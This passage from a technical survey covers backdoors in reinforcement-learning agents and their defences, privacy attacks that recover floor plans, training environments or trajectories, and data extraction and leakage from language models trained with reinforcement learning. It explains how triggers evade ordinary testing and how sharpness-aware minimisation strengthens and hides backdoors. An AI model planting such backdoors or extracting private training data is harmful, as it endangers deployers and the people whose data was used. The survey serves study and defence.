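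Methods that preserve plasticity could make backdoors easier or harder to plant. *Angel or Demon* (Ma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven of them and several combinations in 14,664 training runs, with four kinds of attack that poisoned at most 0.4% of the data. The methods made little difference to attack success when the attacker poisoned an agent from the start of training. They had a larger effect when the attacker retrained a finished agent, and most of them reduced attack success. Weight clipping, which caps the size of each weight, reduced it by 17% on average but also reduced ordinary performance by 20%.

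Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which looks for weights that still work well after small changes, had the opposite effect. On three simulated robots, it raised attack success from 18% to 33% and ordinary performance from 0.75 to 0.81. Combining it with weight clipping and spectral normalisation, which limits how much a layer can amplify its input, raised them to 42% and 0.92. According to the researchers, SAM strengthens the training signal from steps with a trigger and finds weights that later updates disturb less. Even so, more than half of the triggers failed on these robots, so retraining remains much less reliable than the direct weight edits were on Atari.

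### What a test of ordinary return misses

A company could download a pretrained Pong policy, see it win nearly all of 1,000 test games, and still have a policy with a backdoor. The backdoor lowers the return only in games that contain its trigger. If the trigger is a white square in the corner of the screen, it never appears in an ordinary game, so another million games would not reveal the backdoor. Trying random patterns would hardly help either, because there are too many. Even if the company knew the trigger's size and position, nine pixels with 256 shades each allow about 5 × 10²¹ patterns, although some near matches might also work.

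Some backdoors do lower the ordinary return. The edited policies lost 15% in Qbert and 13% in Seaquest. But the company would notice the drop only if it knew how well the clean policy played, and even then it might attribute it to normal variation between training runs.

A pretrained encoder is harder to check because it has no return of its own. The company can test only the policy it builds on top of the encoder, and an ordinary test would miss a trigger there too. These experiments tested backdoors in complete policies, so they do not show how often a backdoor in an encoder would survive the training of a new policy.

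The attacker still has to get the trigger in front of the agent, but the trigger can be an event in the environment rather than a pattern of pixels. In *BACKDOORL*, Wang, Javed and colleagues (2021) built a backdoor into agents trained for two-player contests. The opponent activates it through its own movements, which reduced the victim's win rate by between 17% and 37%. This attacker needs complete control of the victim's training but no access to its observations during play.

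A backdoor with a single target action can cause a disaster. A UNIDOOR agent that lands a simulated spacecraft scored 238 on average without the trigger. When the trigger made it fire the main engine continuously, it crashed every time and averaged −859, far worse than an agent acting at random.

### Detection and removal

Kiourti and colleagues found that defences designed for classifiers did not work on their agents. Two later methods made for agents, BIRD and SHINE, try to reconstruct the trigger and then retrain the policy to remove its effect. The reconstruction searches for the changes to the input that would earn the most poisoned reward.

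Vyas and colleagues tested the defences on agents with TrojDRL backdoors and on agents with edited weights. The table gives the average return after each defence.

| Game | SHINE, TrojDRL | SHINE, edited weights | BIRD, TrojDRL | BIRD, edited weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20.9 | −20.4 | 20.0 | −19.9 |
| Breakout | 330 | 5 | 275 | 17 |
| Space Invaders | 545 | 190 | 548 | 264 |

Both methods largely repaired the TrojDRL agents but failed on the edited ones. BIRD may have helped a little in Space Invaders, where one episode reached 620, slightly above the normal average of about 600. Vyas and colleagues attribute the failures to the defences' focus on observations, and recommend examining the activity of individual units instead. Another possible reason is that editing the weights involves no poisoned reward, so a search based on that reward would fail. The attack's inventors ran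 these tests on only three games, and nobody had adapted the defences to this kind of backdoor.

Vyas and colleagues also argue that the tampered buffer defeats any defence that relies on retraining, because retraining with the same library plants the backdoor again. They did not test this, and the argument fails if the defender retrains with a clean copy of the library.

Retraining without reconstructing the trigger is simpler but less thorough. In Ma and colleagues' tests of UNIDOOR on two control tasks, one to five million further steps of ordinary training weakened the backdoor but did not remove it. A faster version that kept changing the learning rate badly damaged the agent's ordinary performance and weakened the backdoor even less.

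A defender can also watch the agent while it works. *PolicyGuard* (2026) points out that SHINE needs a complete episode before it can identify the affected steps, and by then the agent may already have crashed. *BehaviorGuard* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) instead monitors the agent's action probabilities and suppresses suspicious actions as they occur. It reports that planting a backdoor shifts these probabilities in a consistent way, even when the trigger is absent. If so, the company's 1,000 Pong games would contain evidence of the backdoor that the scores do not reveal. Edited weights could be an exception, because their switch has no effect on the output until the trigger appears.

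Poisoning may leave signs during training. In Ma and colleagues' 2026 experiments, it made the loss much more sensitive to small changes in the weights, and the range of this sensitivity grew more than sevenfold. However, sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) almost eliminated this effect while making the backdoors stronger, so an attacker who uses it would also hide the sign. Normal sensitivity also varies widely between tasks, which makes it hard to set a threshold for an alarm.

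Vyas and colleagues recommend checking where models and software come from. A digital signature can show that a policy file is the one its publisher released, which would expose a tampered copy uploaded under a similar name. A signature gives no protection if the publisher is dishonest or unknowingly trained the policy with a tampered library.

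## What a control agent reveals about its training

A trained agent can leak information about the data and places it learned from. A robot's policy may reveal the floor plan of the building where it trained, and a treatment policy may reveal a doctor's habits. An attacker who has only a copy of the policy can look for the same information, to the extent that the copy matches the original.

### What there is to protect

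The smallest unit of an agent's experience is a transition, one step made up of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. *PrivORL* (Gong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a doctor who reads a diabetic patient's blood sugar, adjusts the insulin dose and records the result. A trajectory is a sequence of steps, such as a driver's trip from home to work. One person may contribute many trajectories, which together show how that person makes decisions. *Preserving Expert-Level Privacy in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Sharma, Vinod and colleagues, 2024) aims to protect these. The environment can be private too. *Reinforcement Unlearning* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) mentions a navigation agent that learns where restricted areas are, and recommendation systems in which each user's history and preferences form a separate environment.

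Protecting a small unit of training data, such as a single trip, does not protect a larger one, such as all of a commuter's trips. If a commuter contributes 200 trips, hiding any one of them still leaves the route to work in the other 199.

Membership inference, deciding whether a given record was used in training, makes most sense in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent trains on a fixed set of recorded trajectories that somebody else supplied. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2019) argue in *How You Act Tells a Lot* that asking about a single data point does not apply to an agent that collects its own data during training, and they study what the policy reveals about the environment instead.

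### Shadow models

Classifiers tend to be more confident about records they trained on than about new ones. An attacker who wants to exploit this has to know how large the difference usually is, and the target alone does not show it. Shadow models, an established technique from attacks on classifiers, provide the missing examples:

1. The attacker trains models of their own on data similar to the target's. These are the shadow models, and the attacker knows exactly what went into each.
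2. The attacker records how each shadow model behaves on records from its training set and on records from outside it.
3. The attacker trains a classifier to tell these two kinds of behaviour apart.
4. The attacker applies the classifier to the target model.

The method requires similar data and a target that behaves like the shadow models. It also works for other facts about training, because the attacker can vary anything they control, including the environment. A control agent gives the attacker less information than a language model, where membership tests can use the probability of every word.

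### Recovering a floor plan

Pan and colleagues first trained a DQN agent to cross a small grid to a goal while avoiding obstacles, using an overhead view of the grid. When they removed all the obstacles, the agent still followed its old route around where they had been. It had memorised the map rather than learned to navigate by sight. This is only one example, and it is unsurprising because an agent gains nothing by looking for obstacles that never move.

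Such a policy contains information about the walls. If an agent two cells to the left of its goal goes up instead of right, there is probably a wall in between. Pan and colleagues used this in an attack that searches for a map whose best policy matches the observed one. They trained agents on 20 random floor plans of 7×7 cells. The agents received the distance to the nearest obstacle in eight directions, as a laser scanner would measure it, rather than a view of the map from above.

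The attack is a genetic algorithm, a search method loosely modelled on natural selection:

1. The attacker generates a set of random maps that obey the known design rules. Each map is a string of 49 zeros and ones, with 1 for a wall.
2. For each map, the attacker trains a policy and counts the states in which it acts like the target policy.
3. The maps with the highest counts survive unchanged.
4. The attacker fills the remaining places with new maps, each made by replacing a stretch of one good map with the same stretch of another and then flipping each cell with a probability of 5%. Maps that break the rules drop out.
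5. The attacker repeats steps 2 to 4 for a set number of rounds.

This kind of search can get stuck on a poor solution, so the researchers ran it eight times from different starting points and kept the map that best matched the policy. The table shows the share of cells recovered correctly. The policy-gradient agents learned action probabilities directly, and the attacker could see those probabilities.

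| Search method | DQN agents | Policy-gradient agents |
|---|---|---|
| Random maps, keeping the best match | 61.31% | 68.55% |
| A reinforcement learning agent that edits the map | 81.63% | 71.42% |
| Genetic algorithm | 89.55% | 95.83% |

On a map of 49 cells, 95.83% accuracy means about two wrong cells on average, and 89.55% about five. Action probabilities help because many maps lead to the same best actions. On one floor plan that Pan and colleagues examined closely, the DQN agent's candidate maps matched its policy better than the policy-gradient agent's maps matched its own, but the DQN agent's maps averaged only about 70% of cells correct.

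The attacker in these tests knew the size of the map, the outer walls, the goal's position, the possible actions and the reward function, and could query the policy freely. The attacker also knew three design rules: all free cells connect, there is exactly one goal, and no wall is more than one cell thick. Pan and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the state space as well. If that included the actual distance readings on the true map, it would help the attacker a great deal, because those readings measure the walls.

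### How good is a guess?

The paper does not report how well an attacker would do using the design rules but not the policy. Even random search uses the policy to choose the best of its random maps.

A rough baseline for the attack depends on how many cells are walls. If 30% are, an attacker who guesses that the building has no inner walls gets 70% of the cells right. That guess obeys every design rule and would beat random search against both kinds of agent. A random map with the right share of walls would do worse, at 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%. Under this assumption, the genetic algorithm reduces the share of wrong cells from 30% to about 10% for DQN agents and 4% for policy-gradient agents. The policies do leak the floor plan, but the 95.83% accuracy for policy-gradient agents should be compared with a baseline nearer 70% than zero.

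The maps are also tiny. Even so, 49 cells allow about 5.6 × 10¹⁴ arrangements before the rules exclude any, and each extra cell doubles that number. The experiments do not show how well the search would work for a real office.

### Identifying the robot

In Pan and colleagues' second attack, the attacker had a list of possible environments and tried to identify the one the agent had trained in. This is the shadow-model method with policies in place of classifiers. They trained 32 policies in each candidate environment, then ran every policy in all the candidates and recorded the average and variance of its rewards in each one. With six candidates, this gives 12 numbers per policy. They trained a linear classifier on eight policies per environment and tested whether it could identify the training environment of the other 24.

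| Task | What differed between candidates | Candidates | Guessing | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one-legged robot) | Torso density, joint friction or strength | 6 | 16.7% | 81.3% |
| HalfCheetah (running robot) | Torso density, joint friction or strength | 6 | 16.7% | 82.3% |
| Bipedal Walker | Speed setting of the robot's body | 9 | 11.1% | 88.9% |
| TORCS (racing car) | Friction of the road and its surroundings | 5 | 20% | 94.3% |

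A driving policy trained on a normal road did equally well on rough and very rough ones, so an attacker cannot identify the training environment by picking the one in which the agent does best. The classifier had to use the whole pattern of results. The friction of the training road could reveal its material or the weather during training.

Here the attack does much better than guessing, and the gap is easy to interpret. The main weakness is that the attacker had a list that always included the true environment and could simulate every entry on it. A manufacturer's rival might have such a list of robot models, but someone who wants to know an unfamiliar building's layout would not.

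Pan and colleagues suggest that a policy trained to work in many environments would reveal less about any one of them. They did not test this, but it fits the first experiment, because an agent that had really learned to navigate would have taken a new route once the obstacles were gone.

### Recognising recorded trajectories

*Membership Inference Attacks Against Temporally Correlated Data in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Gomrokchi, Amin and colleagues, 2021) tested whether an attacker can recognise individual trajectories from an offline training set. One agent explored three robot tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo and recorded its trajectories. A second agent learned from these recordings with batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), which favours actions like those in its data.

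The attacker sees only how the trained agent behaves, but can train shadow agents by collecting similar recordings and running the same training algorithm on them. The attack pairs a recorded trajectory with one that a trained agent produces from the same starting state. Using only the actions from both, a classifier predicts whether the recorded trajectory was in that agent's training data. In a second version, the classifier classifies 50 trajectories together, either all from the training data or all from outside it.

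The table compares episodes of at most 10 steps with the longest episodes tested, which were 500 steps for Hopper and 200 for the others.

| Task | One trajectory, 10 steps | Group of 50, 10 steps | One trajectory, longest | Group of 50, longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 67% | 72% | 84% | 97% |
| HalfCheetah | 55% | 65% | 81% | 96% |
| Ant | 62% | 88% | 79% | 98% |

According to the abstract, accuracy is above 84% for single trajectories and above 97% for groups in all three tasks. The detailed results fall slightly short, since single trajectories reach 84% only for Hopper, but they are still far above the 50% expected from random guessing.

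Longer episodes give the classifier more evidence, but they also produced better agents. Gomrokchi and colleagues think that better agents leak more about their training data because their behaviour follows more predictably from it. The experiment changed episode length and agent quality together, so it cannot separate their effects.

Gomrokchi and colleagues tested whether the order of steps matters to the attack by training its classifier on artificial trajectories assembled from randomly chosen actions. The classifier's accuracy fell significantly in all three tasks. The attack therefore relies on patterns that span several steps, and the agent's behaviour retains these patterns even though most offline training shuffles individual steps. The researchers scrambled the attacker's examples, not the agent's data, so the result does not suggest a defence.

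The attack may work partly by recognising which explorer made a recording, rather than whether that recording was used in training. BCQ learns to act like the explorer that gathered its data, so if the non-members came from a different explorer, the classifier could succeed by noticing a difference in style. The paper does not specify whether the members and non-members came from the same explorer. A stricter test would split one explorer's recordings at random, train BCQ on half and ask the attacker to identify that half.

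### From accuracy to an accusation

Whether an accuracy of 84% is enough to expose somebody depends on how many of the candidates are members. Suppose an attacker has 10,000 trajectories, 1% of which were in the training set, and the classifier is wrong about 16% of both members and non-members. It flags 84 of the 100 members and 1,584 of the 9,900 non-members, so only about 5% of the 1,668 flagged trajectories were in the training set.

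The two error rates can differ. For Hopper's longest episodes, the classifier found 75% of members, and its other reported scores imply that it wrongly flagged about 6.5% of non-members. With those rates, the share of flagged candidates who are members rises from 5% to about 10%. If the candidates are groups and both error rates are 3%, about 25% of flagged groups are members. Gomrokchi and colleagues' attack is therefore a real threat to someone the attacker already suspects is a member, but a poor way to search a large population.

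A better measure is the share of members an attack finds while wrongly flagging very few non-members. Gong and colleagues use this measure in their tests, at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

The owner of a dataset can also use membership inference to find out whether someone trained on it without permission. Gong and colleagues describe ORL-Auditor, a 2024 auditing tool, as inferring which trajectories an agent trained on. An owner can test the whole dataset at once, which avoids the difficulty with single records. But an audit does not keep the data private, and a false alarm means accusing an innocent developer.

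### Private synthetic data

Differential privacy limits what any attacker can learn about one record. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ by a single record. A procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set O of possible outputs,

P(output from D is in O) ≤ e^ε · P(output from D′ is in O) + δ

This ε measures privacy loss and is unrelated to the perturbation budget. A smaller ε means the record makes less difference. The rule also limits membership inference, because the share of members an attack correctly identifies can be at most e^ε times the share of non-members it wrongly flags, plus δ, which is usually tiny. With ε = 1 and a false-alarm rate of 1%, no attack can find more than about 2.7% of members. With ε = 10, e^ε is about 22,000, so the limit at that false-alarm rate is far above 100% and provides no guarantee.

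PrivORL produces synthetic recordings that an owner can release in place of the real ones. It trains a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn random noise into realistic data in many small steps. The model trains first on public data from similar tasks and then on the private data. In the second stage, the algorithm limits each record's influence on every update and adds random noise. A record can be one transition or a whole trajectory. Anyone can then train an agent on the synthetic data without weakening the privacy guarantee.

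Gong and colleagues measured the loss in performance by training agents on the synthetic data. The table gives these agents' average returns over three mazes and three training algorithms. Agents trained on the real data score 79 on the same scale.

| Privacy setting | Each transition protected | Each trajectory protected |
|---|---|---|
| ε = 10 | 69 | 42 |
| ε = 1 | 52 | 30 |

Protecting trajectories reduces performance far more than protecting transitions does. Some of this loss may come from the difficulty of generating long, coherent sequences rather than from the added noise.

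Gong and colleagues also attacked the transition generator with full access to its weights. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the attack on an unprotected generator found 86% of members in a simulated kitchen task and 9% to 13% in the mazes. With protection at ε = 10, it found between 0.6% and 1.9% in all five datasets, about what guessing would achieve. This is good evidence that the protection works against that particular attack, but the formula guarantees so little at ε = 10 that a better attack might still succeed.

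The method also needs suitable public data, which a hospital, for example, may not have. Gong and colleagues used other mazes to prepare for a private maze. Leaving out both this stage and a component that encourages variety cut returns in one maze by about a quarter.

### Protecting a person's habits

Sharma and colleagues protect everything that one expert contributed. Their method starts from the idea that behaviour common to many experts says little about any of them. For the opening part of a recorded trajectory, it computes

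count = Σᵢ πᵢ(a₁ | s₁) · πᵢ(a₂ | s₂) · … · πᵢ(aₖ | sₖ)

where πᵢ(a | s) is the probability that expert i takes action a in state s. The count is the number of experts who would be expected to choose these k actions in these states. If it exceeds a threshold, after the algorithm adds noise to both numbers, the agent can train on that opening without further protection. The rest of the data goes through noisy training, in which each expert contributes at most one step to a batch.

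The shared part can be short. If 3,000 experts each choose the recorded action 90% of the time, about 365 of them (3,000 × 0.9²⁰) will have chosen it at every one of the first 20 steps.

Sharma and colleagues tested the method with 3,000 simulated experts on three simple control tasks and a simulation of HIV treatment. At ε = 10, they report returns close to those of agents trained without privacy protection and higher than those from noisy training alone. On two of the tasks, the best agents used only the shared openings. At small values of ε, too few openings passed the threshold, so the method reverted to noisy training.

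The algorithm requires a fixed list of actions and must be able to query each expert's action probabilities, which no doctor could supply. Sharma and colleagues suggest using models that imitate the experts instead. The guarantee does not cover patients or the environment's dynamics and rewards, so it would not stop someone from reconstructing a floor plan.

### Forgetting an environment

The owner of a building might ask a developer to remove the building's influence from a trained agent. Ye and colleagues call this reinforcement unlearning, and define forgetting an environment as performing badly in it. Their first method lets the agent explore the environment at random, then adjusts the network to lower its Q-values there while keeping them the same elsewhere. Their second method changes how the environment responds to actions and trains the agent on the altered version. They check the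 result by trying to infer the environment from the agent's behaviour before and after unlearning.

This definition is a questionable measure of privacy. An agent that had never seen a building would probably navigate it moderately well using what it learned in others, while one trained to fail there might do noticeably worse. An attacker with a list of candidate buildings could then look for the one where the agent does unusually badly, much as Pan and colleagues' classifier used patterns of reward. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that their definition differs from the usual goal of unlearning, which is to match a model retrained without the data.

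Removal requests also create a new way to attack an agent. *Data Duplication* (2025) describes an adversary who supplies a training environment that closely resembles somebody else's, then asks the developer to make the agent unlearn it. Because the environments are so similar, unlearning one can damage the agent's performance in the other.

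## Recovering training data from language models trained with reinforcement learning

An attacker can only infer a control agent's training data from its choices. But because a language model's actions are words, an attacker can sometimes make it write out its training data directly (data extraction). *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes how attackers recovered hundreds of passages from GPT-2, an early language model, by giving it part of a passage and letting it continue.

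Those passages came from pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. Reinforcement learning comes later and uses much smaller datasets, but a single record in them can matter more. It might be an unpublished exam question with its answer key, or a medical case with a known outcome. Good training questions are also valuable to a developer's competitors.

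### Why researchers expected little memorisation

Before reinforcement learning, developers usually fine-tune a model on example answers. This supervised training raises the probability of a fixed text. If y is the reference answer to question q, each visit to the question pushes the weights in the direction

∇ log π(y | q)

which makes the model more likely to write y word for word. RLVR, which scores the model's own answers with an automatic check, has no such text. The model writes answers o₁, o₂ and so on, and the push is the average of

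Aᵢ ∇ log π(oᵢ | q)

where Aᵢ is the answer's advantage, which can be positive or negative. Suppose training visits a question ten times and the model writes 16 answers each time. Supervised training would push up the same text ten times. RLVR pushes up to 160 different texts, some up and some down, and none of them has to resemble the reference solution.

The rewards also carry little information. With sixteen pass-or-fail results, one visit to a question can add at most 16 bits about the answer key to the weights. That limit does not apply to the question itself, which the model reads in full every time. But both formulas take the question as given and raise only the probability of what follows it, so there is no obvious reason why either would train the model to write the question.

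Early evidence fitted this reasoning. In *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* (2024), Pappu and colleagues tested whether a code-completion model memorised data from three stages of its training: supervised fine-tuning, training the reward model, and reinforcement learning. They counted an example as memorised only if a model trained on it could roughly reproduce it from its opening and a model trained without it could not. According to Xiong and colleagues' summary of the results, examples memorised during fine-tuning mostly stayed memorised after reinforcement learning, but there was minimal evidence that the model memorised data from the other two stages.

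### Getting a model to write its own training questions

In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) showed how to extract training data without knowing how any of it begins. Their attack uses the chat template, the markers that indicate where the user's turn and the model's turn start. Developers usually introduce these markers after pretraining, so a model associates them with data from the later stages of training. They gave the model only the opening of the template, up to the point where a user's message would start. The model then wrote a question and answered it.

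The researchers first tried to recover training data from OLMo 2, a model whose developers have published its fine-tuning data. Comparing texts character by character missed many near copies. One generated multiple-choice problem had the same question and correct answer as a training example but different wrong options, and its similarity score was 0.70, below the usual threshold of 0.9. The researchers therefore used an embedding model, which converts each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The pair then scored 0.986, above their threshold of 0.95. They estimate that character matching undercounts the extracted data at least tenfold. The embedding measure could also overcount, because two textbook problems of the same type can be very similar without either being a copy.

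For reinforcement learning, they turned to Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model with 7 billion parameters that its developers trained from Qwen2.5 using PPO and a public set of questions. They sampled 100,000 continuations of the template's opening. The model consistently wrote a question, some reasoning and an answer, and a number of the questions matched training questions word for word. One asked for the quotient of

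(3z⁴ − 4z³ + 5z² − 11z + 2) / (2 + 3z)

The model's answer also matched the answer key, but dividing the polynomials correctly would give the same result. Only the matching question is evidence of memorisation, since a model is unlikely to generate the same seven coefficients by chance.

### What a likelihood of 10⁻⁵ means

Barbero and colleagues also calculated how likely Qwen2.5 and Open-Reasoner-Zero were to produce each training question. Many questions had become more likely after reinforcement learning, and some had risen from about 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵. If an attacker samples 100,000 times from a model that produces a question with probability 10⁻⁵, then

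expected copies = 100,000 × 10⁻⁵ = 1

chance of at least one copy = 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁵)¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1 − e⁻¹ ≈ 63%

At the original likelihood of 10⁻¹¹, the chance of seeing the question in 100,000 samples would be about one in a million. The attacker doesn't need to target a particular question. If 1,000 questions had reached 10⁻⁵, the same 100,000 samples would contain about 630 of them. A few hours of sampling can therefore recover training questions that are each very unlikely to appear in any one sample, although the attacker still has to work out which samples are real training questions.

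For a question of 40 tokens, a starting probability of 10⁻¹¹ means that the model already gave each token a probability of about 53% on average (the geometric mean) before reinforcement learning. The rise to 10⁻⁵ lifts this average to 75%. A model that starts at 53% has probably seen the question before, or something very close to it. In their OLMo 2 experiments, Barbero and colleagues found that models were much more likely to memorise examples if similar ones appeared in earlier training data. Reinforcement learning may therefore have made familiar questions easier to produce rather than causing the model to memorise new ones.

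Some of the rise may come from learning what type of question to expect rather than from memorising individual questions. A model trained entirely on answering mathematics problems may learn that a mathematics problem usually follows the template's opening, which would make every such problem more likely. The likelihood comparison covers only training questions. Measuring the likelihood of similar questions that the developers left out of training would separate this general effect from memorisation.

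Barbero and colleagues do not determine what causes the increase. One possible cause is that the model's answers often restate the question. In the polynomial example, the reasoning begins by repeating the whole expression, so rewarding that answer also reinforces text that contains the question. But copying from the prompt requires little learning, so this may explain only a small part of the increase.

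### Training a second model on the extracted data

A competitor might care more about whether the extracted questions are useful than whether their wording is exact. Barbero and colleagues tested their usefulness with a different model from the PPO-trained one. They trained Qwen2.5 7B on 57,000 questions using a variant of GRPO, then sampled 100,000 questions and answers from it. They used another language model, Gemini 2.5, to filter out invalid, incomplete or incorrect samples, kept 57,000 of the remaining samples, and trained a fresh copy of Qwen2.5 7B on them. The new model recovered most of the first model's performance on four mathematics benchmarks.

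This makes the commercial threat plausible, but it is weak evidence of memorisation. New questions of the same kind might work just as well as copies, and the filtering added knowledge from a stronger model. The base model matters too. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung, 2026) points out that a related model, Qwen2.5-Math, improves even when its rewards are random. A good benchmark score after training may therefore be weak evidence of the questions' quality.

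The attack does not apply directly to closed models, which users reach only through a company's server. The server inserts the template and puts whatever the user types inside the user's turn, so an attacker can't supply only the template's opening and have the model generate the user's message. The attacker would have to find ordinary text that has the same effect as the template's markers, which Barbero and colleagues consider harder but not necessarily impossible. A competitor could still train on a closed model's ordinary answers, as in model extraction, and might recover fragments of the closed model's training data.

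### Making old data easier to reach

Reinforcement learning can also expose data that it never used. Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, studied email addresses from the Enron corpus, a large collection of company emails that a US regulator made public. Language models had been pretrained on some of these addresses but rarely produced them on request.

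The researchers chose 200 people whose email addresses did not follow six obvious patterns, such as first name, full stop, surname. They asked each model for these addresses before and after GRPO training on 1,052 short factual questions with answers from Wikipedia. None of the training questions contained an email address. In a separate test, they asked the models to list any Enron addresses they could.

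| Model | Addresses recalled, out of 200 | Genuine addresses listed without a name | Refusals when asked for an address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1 → 10 | 0 → 16 | 86% → 81% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 10 → 27 | 5 → 65 | 13% → 7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 31 → 74 | 50 → 83 | 9% → 9% |

DeepSeek-V3.1's recall rose by a factor of 2.4, from 0.155 to 0.370, while its refusal rate did not change, so it had become better at producing the addresses rather than more willing to answer. The figures compare each original model with the checkpoint that leaked most, which exaggerates the effect somewhat. That choice could matter a good deal for Qwen3-8B, which produced only nine more addresses, but it could hardly account for the 43 more from DeepSeek-V3.1.

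A model that guessed more freely might also produce more real addresses. To check for this, Zhang and Mireshghallah invented 100 people with addresses that appear nowhere in the corpus. The models never produced any of these decoys. Among the addresses that DeepSeek-V3.1 listed without a name, the share that were real stayed at 82%. Both results are evidence that the models were not just guessing more.

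The decoys control less well for skilled guessing. Each combined part of a name with an arbitrary two-digit number, so no convention would produce it. Some of the 200 real addresses may still follow a convention other than the six the researchers removed, such as a shortened surname. If so, a model that got better at applying company conventions would recover more real addresses but still no decoys. Invented people with realistic addresses would be a stricter control.

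The "benign" training facts were also somewhat similar to the private ones. One example is a question about a named person's birthday. Recalling a person's birthday is similar to recalling their email address, so training on birthdays could plausibly improve recall of email addresses. The experiments used only this set of facts, so they don't establish whether training on mathematics would also improve recall of private data.

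In this case, the addresses were not in the reinforcement learning data, so the model must have learned them earlier, or learned enough to guess them. Removing personal details from that data would therefore not prevent the leak. An attacker who can pay a company to fine-tune its model could submit harmless trivia as training data, and a check for private information would not flag it.

### Memorising its own mistakes

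RLVR makes models memorise some new content, but the clearest example is text the models write themselves. In *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) trained six models with GRPO on factual questions. The reward depended only on the final answer, so a model could include false statements in its reasoning and still receive the full reward. In the paper's illustration, the model correctly answers "Mount Everest" but says in its reasoning that the mountain is in Arizona.

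The researchers took false statements from rewarded answers and turned each into a multiple-choice question, with the false statement as one of the options. They measured how often later versions of the model chose it, compared with the version just before training on that answer:

memorisation = average recall afterwards − recall just before

Recall of false statements about questions in the training set rose by 4.83 percentage points on average, compared with 0.17 points for false statements about questions outside it. Retracting a false statement later in the reasoning made almost no difference, because every token in an answer gets the same advantage, including those in claims the model later rejects.

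Memorisation was generally strongest for hard questions, possibly because GRPO gives a right answer a larger advantage when fewer of the answers to a question are right. A right answer has an advantage of 1 if 8 of 16 answers are right, but about 3.9 if it is the only one, so training reinforces any false statement in a lone right answer nearly four times as strongly.

An increase of about five points is modest, and a model that picks a false statement from a list may never write it unprompted. However, the likelihood of the statements, measured directly, also rose sharply after training, which makes the result less likely to be a quirk of multiple-choice tests. For privacy, the finding suggests that what the model writes in its rewarded answers matters as much as what the dataset contains. If a prompt included a patient's details and the model repeated them while reasoning towards a correct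 answer, training would reinforce them too. This remains a prediction, because Atmakuru and Goyal studied false facts rather than personal data.

### Auditing a model for training questions

An auditor who already holds a question may want to know whether a developer trained on it. This is membership inference, and it matters to the owner of a private benchmark who suspects that a competitor has used it. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards*, built a method for RLVR called Divergence-in-Behavior Auditing, or DIBA. The auditor needs the trained model's token probabilities, a copy of the model from before RLVR, and a program that checks answers. DIBA then works as follows:

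1. Both models answer the question several times. Four to eight answers from each are enough.
2. The auditor compares how often each model is right.
3. The auditor measures how far the trained model's token probabilities have moved from the old model's on the trained model's own answers.
4. A small classifier combines these measurements into a score. It learns how to do so from similar questions whose membership the auditor already knows.

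Liu and colleagues report the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen training question scores higher than a randomly chosen question from outside the training set. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. They tested models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, trained on competition mathematics with GRPO or DAPO, a variant of GRPO that skips questions the model always gets right or always gets wrong.

| Questions tested | GRPO, 3B | DAPO, 3B | GRPO, 7B | DAPO, 7B |
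|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Both models always right | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Both models always wrong | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| All others | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.94 |

DIBA works best on questions that the model could learn from. A question that the model always gets right hardly changes the weights, so it leaves little for an auditor to find. DIBA's false alarms were mostly easy questions from outside the training set, on which the model had improved by training on other questions.

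At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, DIBA found 7% to 15% of the training questions, while the older methods found at most 1.6%. The test had 508 questions, so a 0.1% rate allows no false alarms. These percentages therefore count the training questions that scored higher than every outside question, and a larger test could give a different result. The conditions also favoured the auditor. When the known examples came from a different source, the AUC could still exceed 0.7, but only if the examples were chosen carefully. Results varied more when the training algorithms differed.

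### Why a likelihood test can miss what DIBA finds

Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026) report a result in *From Representation to Readout* that seems to suggest the opposite. They trained Qwen2-7B with GRPO on 640 questions, including 64 from the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, and kept another 64 benchmark questions out of training. They then applied a standard likelihood test, which assumes that a model gives a higher probability to the reference solution of a question it trained on.

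| Model | AUC of the likelihood test |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.491 |
| Supervised training, one pass | 0.661 |
| Supervised training, two passes | 0.908 |
| RLVR, similar exposure to two passes | 0.494 |

The test works very well after supervised training but fails after RLVR, even though RLVR changed the model's behaviour. The model's accuracy on the training questions rose from 14.1% to 17.0%, while its accuracy on the other benchmark questions fell from 13.2% to 8.8%, widening the gap from 0.9 to 8.2 percentage points.

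Both findings can hold because the two methods measure different things. Suppose the reference solution to a problem uses factorisation, but the model learns to solve it by substitution, and its success rate rises from 30% to 80%. The likelihood test checks whether the model has become more likely to write the factorisation, which it has not, because the reward depended only on the final answer. DIBA detects the change because it compares the model's success rates and its own answers before and after training.

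Further evidence supports this explanation. Liu and colleagues ran likelihood tests on the reference solutions for their own models and got AUCs of only 0.51 to 0.59, so the two studies agree where they overlap. In Dai and colleagues' experiment, RLVR made the reference solutions much less likely, but by almost exactly the same amount for training questions as for other questions, so the change did not reveal which questions had been in training.

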